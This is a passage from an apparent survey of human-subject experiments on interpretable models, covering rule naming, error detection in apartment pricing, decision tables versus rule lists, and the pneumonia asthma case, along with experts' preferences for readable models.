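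Asking readers to name a concept can test whether they have turned its conditions into a single chunk. People study a program that defines a concept under a meaningless label, such as p1, and then say what the concept is. Predicate recognition, R(S, p), is the share of people who give the correct ordinary name. Naming time, N(S, p), is how long they study the program before giving a name.

Someone has to judge whether each name is correct, which can be hard. "Grandfather" is too narrow for "grandparent" and counts as wrong, but another answer said that X and Y "are connected via an internode", which is accurate but not a name anyone would use. People can also apply a concept they can't name. Students who gave "grandparent" a wrong name still averaged 5.04 out of 7 on the questions, well above the guessing baseline. For "ancestor", students who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08, about the same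 as guessing.

Students who found the right name scored higher on all four relations. Answering the questions may have helped some of them find the name, so this does not show that the name helped them answer. Muggleton and colleagues asked some students for the name before the questions and others afterwards, and found no general benefit from thinking about it first. Asking for a name also works as a measure only for concepts that already have one.

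### Catching the model's mistakes

Someone who understands a model might be expected to notice when it is wrong. This requires knowledge of both the model and the world, and a test has to separate justified doubt from general distrust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a pricing formula and asked them to price ten ordinary apartments and two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. For each apartment, people predicted the formula's price, then saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

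The researchers measured how far people's estimates were from the formula's price. For the ordinary apartments, it was usually sensible to stay close to that price, because the formula was more accurate than most people. For the two odd apartments, a large distance suggests that people noticed the formula's mistake. The test needs both kinds of apartment, because someone who takes a fifth off every price would appear to have spotted the mistakes if only the odd ones were included.

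Every group saw the same apartments and predictions, but the formula was either visible or hidden and had either two or eight attributes. Differences between groups therefore had to come from the presentation. People who could see the two-attribute formula were best at predicting its output, but those who could see either formula were less likely to correct its mistakes. This disadvantage nearly disappeared when the researchers added a warning about the unusual apartments, so the test had evidently measured attention as well as understanding.

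Another experiment in the series used a measure called weight of advice. People gave an estimate before and after they saw the model's prediction, and the score is

(second estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate).

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises their estimate to $900,000, they have moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. This measures how much people rely on a model, and heavy reliance is good only when the model's predictions are reliable. People may follow a model closely because they understand it or because they have stopped trying to understand it.

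### Performance on the real task

The most direct approach is to see whether people make better decisions with a model than without it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether easier measures lead to the same conclusions. People looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. They were shown explanations from a simulated AI, which were either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group predicted the AI's answer, and another gave their own with the AI's help.

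| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Giving their own answer** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, showed no difference between explanations using pictures of similar meals and those using lists. When people made decisions with the AI's recommendations, the pictures made them much better at overruling the AI when it was wrong. Yet most preferred the lists, the reverse of the preference in the simulation task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who must predict an AI have to study its explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can ignore it and accept the recommendation.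 Neither simulation scores nor preferences from the decision task would have led a designer to choose the more effective explanation.

Overall accuracy on the real task can also mislead. People who saw explanations were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those without an AI. But the AI itself was right on 75 percent of the meals, so a person who copied every recommendation would have done just as well. The cases in which the AI was wrong are more informative. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could achieve.

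Watching people more closely can change a study's result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 participants to think aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the pictures of similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations probably made the participants study them harder.

### Students, crowdworkers and small models

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who are cheaper and easier to find than pathologists. This is reasonable for questions about memory or reading that apply to almost everyone, but riskier for questions about chunks, because experts have chunks that other people lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an expert may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, testing laypeople would lead to choosing the wrong model.

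Comprehensibility scores depend on who is tested, even among students. In a pilot of Muggleton's test, 13 of 16 computing students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in logic programming, answered every question correctly. The test would have found almost no difference between sets of rules with that group. The cognitive science students in the main experiment had less training and made enough mistakes to allow a comparison. This is why C(S, P) includes S, the group of readers, and why a comprehensibility score is incomplete without a description of them.

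Study participants also differ from real users in time and motivation. The people who predicted the AI's answers about meals spent an average of seven minutes on the study and earned two dollars. A scientist may spend days on a model relevant to her research, while a nurse at a bedside may have only a few seconds.

The models in these tests were also small. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used six attributes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used at most eight, and Piltaver and colleagues used trees with no more than ten leaves. Piltaver's team wanted to include a tree that people would find very difficult, but couldn't grow one from the data on animals. A high score on a tree of that size is poor evidence that people could follow one like Quinlan's chess tree, which has 177 nodes.

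## Which readable models can people use correctly?

Two readable models of the same size can differ greatly in how well people use them. To find out why, researchers have changed one thing about a model at a time, such as its form on the page, its length, the names of its parts or whether people can see it.

### Tables, trees and ordered lists

The soybean tree from earlier can also take the form of a decision table, with one row for each leaf:

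| Rainfall | Temperature | Leaves | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | any | any | healthy |
| not low | cool | any | diseased |
| not low | warm | spotted | diseased |
| not low | warm | clear | healthy |

As an ordered list, the same model looks like this:

- If rainfall is low, the plant is healthy.
- Otherwise, if the weather is cool, it is diseased.
- Otherwise, if the leaves are spotted, it is diseased.
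- Otherwise, it is healthy.

A reader of the list has to go back through the first two lines to find out when spotted leaves matter, but the table shows all three conditions in one row.

Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested tables, trees and rules on inexperienced users with a credit-scoring problem in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). People were more accurate with tables and preferred them, according to the summary by Lage, Chen and colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). But Yuan, Nov and Bertini, in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), mention an experiment in which trees helped people simulate investment strategies better than tables did. In another, structured text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action.

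The evidence against ordered lists is more consistent. Lage and colleagues report that in a 2016 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec, people described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately with unordered rule sets than with ordered lists.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five matching questions about a much shorter ordered list, both of which approximated the same random forest for diabetes risk. One question about the list required students to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication. About 65 percent got it right, compared with 91 percent for the matching question about the tree. Students were also more accurate with the tree over all five questions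 (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would occur about one time in fifty if the two forms were equally clear). In a second test, which used models for balancing a pole on a moving cart, the students' accuracy did not differ significantly between a tree and an unordered rule set.

Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, tested five kinds of rule model on 66 students from a machine learning course. Each student used one model of each kind to predict whether two credit card customers would default. Students were least accurate with the ordered list, although it had only about 15 conditions and two of the other kinds had 23 and 35. They took longest with those two, so length in this experiment mainly slowed them down. The order of the rules seems to have made them less accurate. Wang suspects the words "else if" caused the problem, but the evidence is weak because each student made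 only two predictions per model.

Each of the three teams was comparing its own method with rivals, so it had a reason to hope that the ordered list would do badly. But the teams were promoting different methods (unordered sets, trees, and rules with several values per condition), and the ordered list did worst each time. Bastani's team also had to adapt the questions to each model, which may explain part of the difference. People may do much better with the CORELS list for reoffending, which has only four lines, fewer than the lists that Bastani's and Wang's students read.

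### Rules set out in columns

Unordered rules are still slow to read if every rule is a separate sentence and the same attribute appears in a different place each time. Yuan and colleagues tested a layout that gives each attribute its own column. They recruited 338 people online and showed them 18 rules over eight attributes, with at most three conditions per rule. The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot, people had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed the attributes after minerals and invented a disease.

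One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three saw them in columns, with the values shown as words, small coloured symbols, or both. Some questions were about the prediction for a given case, such as what the matching rules mostly predict for someone with high calcium. Others were about the rules behind a given prediction, such as which level of magnesium was most common among the rules that predict high risk.

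People needed about 40 seconds per question when the rules were written as ordinary text. Arranging the rules in columns saved 18 to 19 seconds on questions about predictions and 7 to 11 seconds on the reverse questions. Replacing words with symbols saved one more second on prediction questions and four more on reverse questions. The benefit of columns fits Huysmans's result, since rules in columns are close to a decision table. Changing the format does not reduce predictive accuracy because the rules stay the same.

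The experiment could not show whether columns prevent mistakes, because people answered nearly all the questions about predictions correctly in every layout. The researchers had expected this, since they designed the tasks to measure speed. Everyone had also watched a tutorial and passed a quiz before starting.

### Depth, length and new concepts

Piltaver's group then ran its survey about trees with 69 people and 98 questions, and published the results as *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016). The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split, the depth of the tree and the way they drew it. The depth of the deepest leaf a person needed to reach to answer a question had the most influence on how easy a tree was to understand, though researchers usually overlook it.

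This applies to people who can look at the tree as they use it. Someone who has to work from memory, as Michie's human window requires, presumably has to remember every leaf.

Lage and colleagues measured how much each kind of complexity in a rule set slows people down. They invented aliens who needed either a meal or a medicine, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules linked conditions, such as the weather and the alien's mood, to the foods or drugs that would suit it. People had to choose a suitable item, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one condition would affect a suggested item's suitability.

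Six experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and the number of times each condition recurred. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in more than one rule. In some versions, the researchers defined it on a separate line and used its name in the rules. In others, they wrote out the whole combination each time. The table shows the estimated effect on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

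| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| Each condition recurs once more | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

One new concept thus slowed people about as much as five or six extra rules. The effects of adding new concepts and of naming them were statistically clear for both meals and medicines, while the effect of recurring conditions was clear for neither. The two effects of length were clear only for medicines, according to the figures in the researchers' table, although their text says meals. A program that penalises every rule or leaf equally would therefore miss most of what slowed these readers down.

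The researchers had expected named concepts to save time by making the rules shorter, but the experimental design gave names little chance to help. Each named concept occurred only twice, people had to use all of them to answer, and every question was about a different alien, so readers had to learn each name and could hardly ever reuse it. A pathologist who thinks about "leaf spots with yellow halos" every day already knows that concept. Michalski's chunks were familiar units of this kind, whereas Lage's experiments measured the effort of learning new ones.

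None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a set of practice questions. Weaker readers might have made more mistakes with the harder rules instead of just slowing down. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were four to five and a half times lower when people had to say what a change would do than when they had to choose a suitable item.

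### Familiar names and invented concepts

Muggleton and colleagues tested the effects of names and invented concepts with 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had all taken a course in logic programming. Each student studied four programs, for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", and answered seven questions about each. The target relation was always called p. For some students, the rules used "father" and "mother", and people had ordinary first names. For others, the rules called these relations q1 and q2, and people had two-letter codes. For each student, two of the four programs included an invented concept, p1, that stood for "parent".

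Familiar names raised the average score on all four relations. The effect was statistically significant only for "grandfather", at about 1.6 points out of 7, and came close to significance for "great-grandparent", at 1.1 points. Someone who reads "father" already knows that a father's father is a grandfather and that nobody is their own parent, but can't tell from the name "q1" which relation it stands for.

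As mentioned earlier, students who found the right name for p also did better. The gap was widest for "ancestor":

| Relation | Score with the correct name | Score with a wrong name | Score with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

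Able students may simply be better at both naming and answering. But in the London pilot study, about a third of the students made notes on the test paper, and some of these notes show students giving p and p1 meaningful names before answering the questions. Nobody had told them to do this, so they evidently found names useful.

The invented concept, p1, had much less effect. It should have helped most with "great-grandparent", where it cuts eight rules to three. It raised scores there by about 1.6 points, but only among students who saw the unfamiliar names and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09), especially since the researchers looked at several relations and conditions. Students who read "father" and "mother" may not have needed p1, because they could supply "parent" themselves.

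The strongest evidence for familiar names comes from "grandfather", but that result needs extra caution. As printed, the version with the invented concept defines p as "X is a parent of Z, and Z is the father of Y". This includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father, so it isn't the definition of a grandfather. If students saw the program in this form, those who called it "grandfather" had misread it. The error might help explain why so few students gave the expected name for a relation that should have been easy. It might also explain why "grandfather" was the only relation for which the benefit of familiar names depended significantly on whether p1 was present.

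Muggleton's and Lage's experiments both show that a program made shorter by a concept new to the reader is not necessarily easier to use. Predicate invention gives a program the structure of an expert's description, but readers benefit fully only once they recognise the invented concept.

### Showing people the formula

In their pricing experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested transparency by showing or hiding a formula that used two or eight attributes. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. The researchers recruited all 3,800 participants from an online marketplace, and nobody took part twice.

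| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the worst overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first priced every apartment without the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

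People who saw the two-attribute formula were best at predicting its output, but those who saw the eight-attribute formula were worst in both experiments that measured this, worse even than people who saw no formula. Seeing eight numbers apparently confused people more than it helped them, although the formula fits on a few lines and most researchers would call it interpretable.

Understanding the formula did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were equally far from the formula's prices whether they could see a two-attribute formula or were using a hidden eight-attribute one. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the formula more closely, because it priced ordinary apartments better than they did. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-attribute formula, but they did not act on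 that confidence, and the difference disappeared in the second. In the third, people changed their first estimates by about the same amount whichever version they saw. Calling a hidden model a human expert also did not change how closely people followed it.

The worst overpricing in the first three experiments was for an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the formula counted each bathroom at full value. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people with no model. Those who could see the formula did worse than those who couldn't.

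The visible formula may have done harm because people who saw it correctly guessed that it would give a very high price, and then had that number in front of them when they made their own estimate. People without the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower guess. This might explain why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people had their own earlier estimates in view. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's price, and the visible formula was still harmful when people got no warning.

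The researchers suggest information overload as the cause, because the warning removed most of the harm. "Overload" seems a strong word for the fourth experiment, where the formula had only two attributes. Perhaps the visible arithmetic drew attention away from the apartment and toward the calculation. Either way, the remedy is easy to implement, since a program can flag unusual cases or ask for the user's own estimate first. But the program needs some way to detect unusual cases, and it would not flag a mistake on a case that looks ordinary.

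The participants were laypeople who each spent a short time with one kind of model. The researchers made better use of the same formula. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They were looking for the formula's weaknesses, while the participants were trying to price apartments. This is consistent with the results of Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants studied explanations more closely when the task required it. A readable formula may therefore help an auditor find a type of mistake in advance, even if it doesn't help a user notice one when it happens.

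### Checking the rules for a robot

An auditor's job is harder than applying a rule to one case, because the auditor has to consider everything the rules allow. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this with formal specifications, which engineers use to state what a robot must and must not do. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation that combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not" and attaches them to periods of time. One condition might require a robot to reach a flag within the first 20 steps, and another to keep away from an opponent at every step.

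The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods. Each saw 30 situations from a grid-based game of capture the flag, together with a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some of the plans it allowed would lose. The specification appeared as a formula, indented English or a decision tree.

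On average, people were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "every plan wins" each time could expect 50 percent. Neither the format nor the length of the specifications, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, significantly affected accuracy, although people preferred the English version.

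People usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous case to misjudge, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

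Participants in Yuan's experiment scored nearly perfectly, but their task was very different. They looked up the rules that matched a description, while Siu's participants had to search all possible plans for a single failure, and a translation into English does not shorten that search. Scores were higher when the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people only had to judge whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. However, besides having an easier task, those participants had training in the notation and only two answers to choose from.

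The parts of these specifications translate directly into natural language, as Michalski's postulate requires. But the specifications still failed as a basis for checking a robot, at least for people who had just learned the game. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

### Accuracy and understanding in the same study

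Most of these experiments used a single model or models made by hand, so they show how well people use a readable model but not how much accuracy is lost by choosing one. Wang measured both. On the credit card data, the five kinds of rule model were right on 80 to 82 percent of new cases, a random forest on 82 percent and XGBoost on 83 percent. Wang's own method matched the random forest's accuracy with about ten conditions, and students were also fastest with it and among the most accurate. A condition in these models can list several values, such as "California or Texas or Arizona or Oregon", so a person reading ten conditions may have to read more than ten values.

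Wang chose the credit card data for the student test because its models were the smallest. Census data on income would have been a harder test. On that data, Wang's method reached 80 percent with 14 conditions, the best rule model reached 84 percent with 67, and XGBoost reached 87 percent. The best rule model closed about half of the gap between Wang's method and XGBoost, but a reader would have to work through nearly five times as many conditions. Nobody tested whether students could still use a model that long correctly.

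In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared readable models with black boxes in two areas of public policy. They measured predictive accuracy, tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important attribute, and asked people to rate their own understanding of the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and human understanding, and people did not understand the readable models better than the black boxes. They suggest that the readable models were harder to understand than they look, and that additional information about a model may have confused people.

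Confusion from additional information would also explain why people in the pricing experiments were worst at predicting the output of the visible eight-attribute formula. But they predicted the visible two-attribute formula better than any hidden one, which suggests that a readable form can help. The results are compatible if it helps only when the model is very small. If so, the result of comparing readable models with black boxes will depend on how large the readable models are. Bell's measures also test for less understanding than Michalski required, because someone can name a model's most important attribute from a summary chart without knowing how the model combines it with the others.

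## What do experts do with a model they can read?

Most people in those experiments knew little about the model's subject and lost nothing if they misread the model. An expert can compare a readable model with what she already knows. She may find faults that no test on held-out cases would reveal, but she may also reject a model that predicts well because it looks wrong to her.

### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

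In the 1990s, a team of doctors and computer scientists, mainly from Pittsburgh, wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), they compared eight learning methods, including neural networks, logistic regression and if-then rules, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11 percent of these patients had died.

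Ordinary accuracy was of little use here. A model that called every patient low-risk would be right almost 90 percent of the time, but it would send home everyone who was going to die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, therefore told their rule learner to treat a death among "low-risk" patients as a more expensive mistake than an unnecessary hospital stay. On 4,352 test patients, the results changed with the price of a death:

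| Cost of a missed death (unnecessary stay = 1) | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 44.6% |

The doctors wanted the death rate among patients called low-risk to be about 1 percent. The rule set that achieved this was right less than half the time.

The eight methods each picked out the safest 10 to 60 percent of patients, and the death rates in these groups were within one percentage point of each other. The differences were clearer when Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tried 11 models on a second collection of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. A set of neural networks was best at predicting deaths and severe complications. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible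 Models for HealthCare*, reported an AUC of 0.86 for this set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small gains in accuracy are worth pursuing for such a common and expensive disease.

### The rule about asthma

Yet the team had decided against using neural networks on real patients. The rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked its doctors about this, who considered asthma a serious risk but decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often put them straight into intensive care. This treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

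A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of this prediction would have withheld the treatment that made the prediction true. The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women might also receive especially intensive treatment, in which case the network might have classed them as safe to send home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

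The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, so probably no one grasped a whole set at once. But finding this fault only required reading one short rule. The story comes from Caruana's later accounts, and the rule appears in neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper.

### Why the test set missed the fault

Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, and 20 in 100 would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts a risk of 5 percent. The test patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the test confirms the prediction. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the risk at home, which isn't in the data.

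In 1997, Cooper and colleagues explicitly stated their study's assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They noted that the ideal test would assign patients to home or hospital at random, but that this would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. The assumption clearly fails for asthmatic patients.

In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that models score better on a test set if they learn such patterns. Correcting the effect of asthma will probably lower the model's measured accuracy, even though it makes the model safer to use. A readable model that scores slightly lower than a black box may therefore be better for the decision it informs. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on that decision. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing treatment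 should keep the asthma effect, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

### Editing the model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the same 14,199 patients to train the pneumonia GAM that Weld later described. It had a curve for each of the 46 attributes and heat maps for ten pairs of attributes. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma showed the old pattern at once. The researchers write that an expert can repair the model by deleting the graph, which sets the effect of asthma to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

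For example, suppose a patient's predicted risk would be 11 percent without the asthma term. If the model has learned a contribution of −0.5 for asthma, the predicted risk falls to 7 percent. Deleting the term brings it back to 11 percent, but this still leaves asthma adding no risk. Redrawing the term at +0.5 raises the predicted risk to 17 percent, but the expert has to supply that number from outside the data.

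Caruana recommends keeping asthma in the data so that the model learns its effect in one place, where someone can edit it. If asthma were removed and the model retrained, other attributes that often occur with it, such as wheezing, could absorb part of its effect, and the fault would be harder to find.

The GAM also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The rule learner of the 1990s did not produce a rule about chest pain, so the team missed this pattern despite having a readable model. The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem. The database stored normal and missing values as zero, so 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120.

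These discoveries are real, but the people who made them had built the model and already knew about asthma. Caruana and colleagues did not test how many such faults a practising doctor would find among 56 graphs. In the apartment-pricing experiments, too, the researchers knew the formula's weakness in advance, but many of the people who used the formula did not notice it.

### Comprehensible, justifiable and plausible

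The doctors objected to the asthma rule even though it is easy to understand and apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints set by the user's existing knowledge. They distinguish justifiability from comprehensibility, which is whether people can apply the model, and from plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing.

They illustrate the differences with weather forecasts. Anyone can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd days and falls on even ones, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast.

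In their view, a model has to be comprehensible before anyone can check whether it is justifiable, and justifiable before it can be plausible. The asthma rule was comprehensible but conflicted with medical knowledge. Once the doctors had thought of intensive care, the pattern made sense to them as a fact about hospital records, but it was still dangerous as a guide to treatment. An expert's acceptance of a pattern therefore doesn't show what the pattern is good for.

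### Rules that neurologists would follow

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, tested whether justifiability affects experts' willingness to use a model. They wanted short rules that would help doctors recognise early dementia from a patient's age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory and orientation tests. Their rule learner, FOCL, produced lists that were accurate but sometimes medically absurd. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

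The researchers then gave FOCL monotonicity constraints, which specify the direction in which each attribute can count. Mistakes on the tests and greater age could count only as signs of impairment, and more education only as a sign of normality. FOCL skipped any condition that broke these constraints. Over 50 random splits of the data, it was right 90.7 percent of the time with the constraints and 90.6 percent without them.

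Two neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow each of 32 rule lists in screening patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of the lists were learned with the constraints.

| | Lists without constraints | Lists with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its aim was comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with it, so their preference is better evidence. Both neurologists' ratings depended more on the number of violations than on the number of conditions. But a score of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal, so agreement with known directions of effect made the lists less objectionable without making them acceptable. This may be because doctors were used to adding up the mistakes on a test and comparing the total with a threshold.

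The constraints did not reduce accuracy because FOCL usually had several equally good conditions to choose from. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier search that found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training cases. Here the Rashomon effect again allowed the program to choose a model that experts preferred. The strange conditions mostly came late in a rule, where few patients were left and chance patterns were common.

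*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, takes a similar approach. Clinicians specify which attributes should only ever raise or only ever lower a prediction, and the training incorporates their answers.

### When people prefer the longer rule

Many learning programs penalise long rules on the assumption that people prefer short ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this assumption with 390 people recruited online, who made nearly 3,000 judgments about rules learned from data in four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people weakly preferred longer ones. The participants were not specialists, so the result is about how convincing a rule seems to the public. It does not show that people could apply the longer rules better.

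One possible reason is Michalski's distinction between characteristic descriptions, which list what the members of a class have in common, and discriminant descriptions, which include only what distinguishes the class from other classes. The soybean program's short rule for purple seed stain (normal leaves, abnormal seeds, normal seed size) was discriminant. Adding "the seeds are purple" might not change which plants the rule covers. A program that penalizes every condition would delete the addition, but a pathologist would probably find the longer rule more convincing because it includes the sign she uses to recognize the disease.

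The extra condition can also be useful. If a new disease damaged the seeds and turned them black but left the leaves normal, only the short rule would misdiagnose it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count unnecessary conditions as a defect in an explanation, which is reasonable when the reader wants to know why the model gave one prediction. But when the reader wants to know what the disease looks like, those conditions are part of the description.

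Fürnkranz and colleagues also relate their results to several cognitive biases. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, usually because the added detail fits their mental picture. A plant can't be more likely to have mildew and wet leaves than to have mildew, but the fuller description may sound more like a sick plant. People also tend to ignore sample size, so they may be more impressed by a long rule that was right about all four plants it covered than by a short one that was right about 380 of 400. And they tend to favour names they recognise, which makes rules with familiar terms more appealing.

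However, a preference for longer rules is not always a mistake. The conjunction fallacy is an error about how likely conditions are to occur together, while a rule predicts what follows when they do. Adding a condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases but may make it right more often in those cases. To tell good judgement from bias, researchers have to compare people's preferences with each rule's accuracy and the number of cases that support it.

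### Cost estimates at a car maker

Experts outside medicine also give up accuracy to get a model they can question. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied cost experts at a German car manufacturer who estimate what a product will cost while engineers are still designing it. The experts worked through several versions of a task based on their own job, with three types of model. Boosted trees were the most accurate and the hardest to explain. The other two were a linear formula and case-based reasoning, which estimates cost from similar earlier products. In most situations, the experts preferred one of these two simpler models.

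Hammann and Wouters explain this by the experts' need to work with the estimate after they receive it. They have to defend it to engineers and managers, compare it with their own guesses, and adjust it for things the model leaves out. Explainability mattered more in four situations:

- The project was hard to predict.
- The estimate was for a complete product.
- The estimate was far from the target cost.
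- Development was at an early stage.

Two measures of how much the experts valued each quality gave different results, so the strength of their preference is uncertain. The study measured which models experts choose, so it doesn't show that preferring simple models improved the final estimates or the cars.

In the third situation, when an estimate is far above the target, a careful expert wants to find out why, and a formula lets her trace the difference to particular parts. But she may also be looking for a reason to dismiss bad news. Hammann and Wouters mention research suggesting that people are especially likely to discount a computer's advice when it conflicts with their business goals. A readable formula gives such people more details to dispute.

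### Choosing attributes that people understand

An expert can judge a rule only if she knows what its attributes mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, build this requirement into the choice of attributes. They ask people to answer eight or nine questions about each attribute on a five-point scale, such as how well they understand it and its relation to the outcome, and average the answers. A program finds the ten attributes that predict best and keeps the five of those that people understand best, whereas an ordinary program would keep the five best predictors.

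They tried this on data about telephone customers who switch companies and on medical measurements that reveal whether someone smokes. They report that accuracy stayed high and that the explanations look more understandable, but they have not yet tested them on users. The ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding, and the participants came from the researchers' contacts and those contacts' networks, not from the groups that would use the models. A hospital would need ratings from its own doctors, who may understand a blood measurement better than a customer category.

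The asthma problem was easier to notice because it involved a familiar attribute. As Caruana remarks, nobody needs medical training to question a rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. If the program had learned a similar rule about an obscure blood value, only a specialist could have found it suspicious. Familiarity did not prevent the problem, however, which arose even though everyone on the project knew what asthma was.

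### Do experts reward models that agree with them?

If experts prefer models that match their beliefs, and programs learn to produce such models, experts may never learn anything new from a machine. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledged that a rule that violates expectations might lead to new insights, and that their program excluded such rules however strongly the data supported them.

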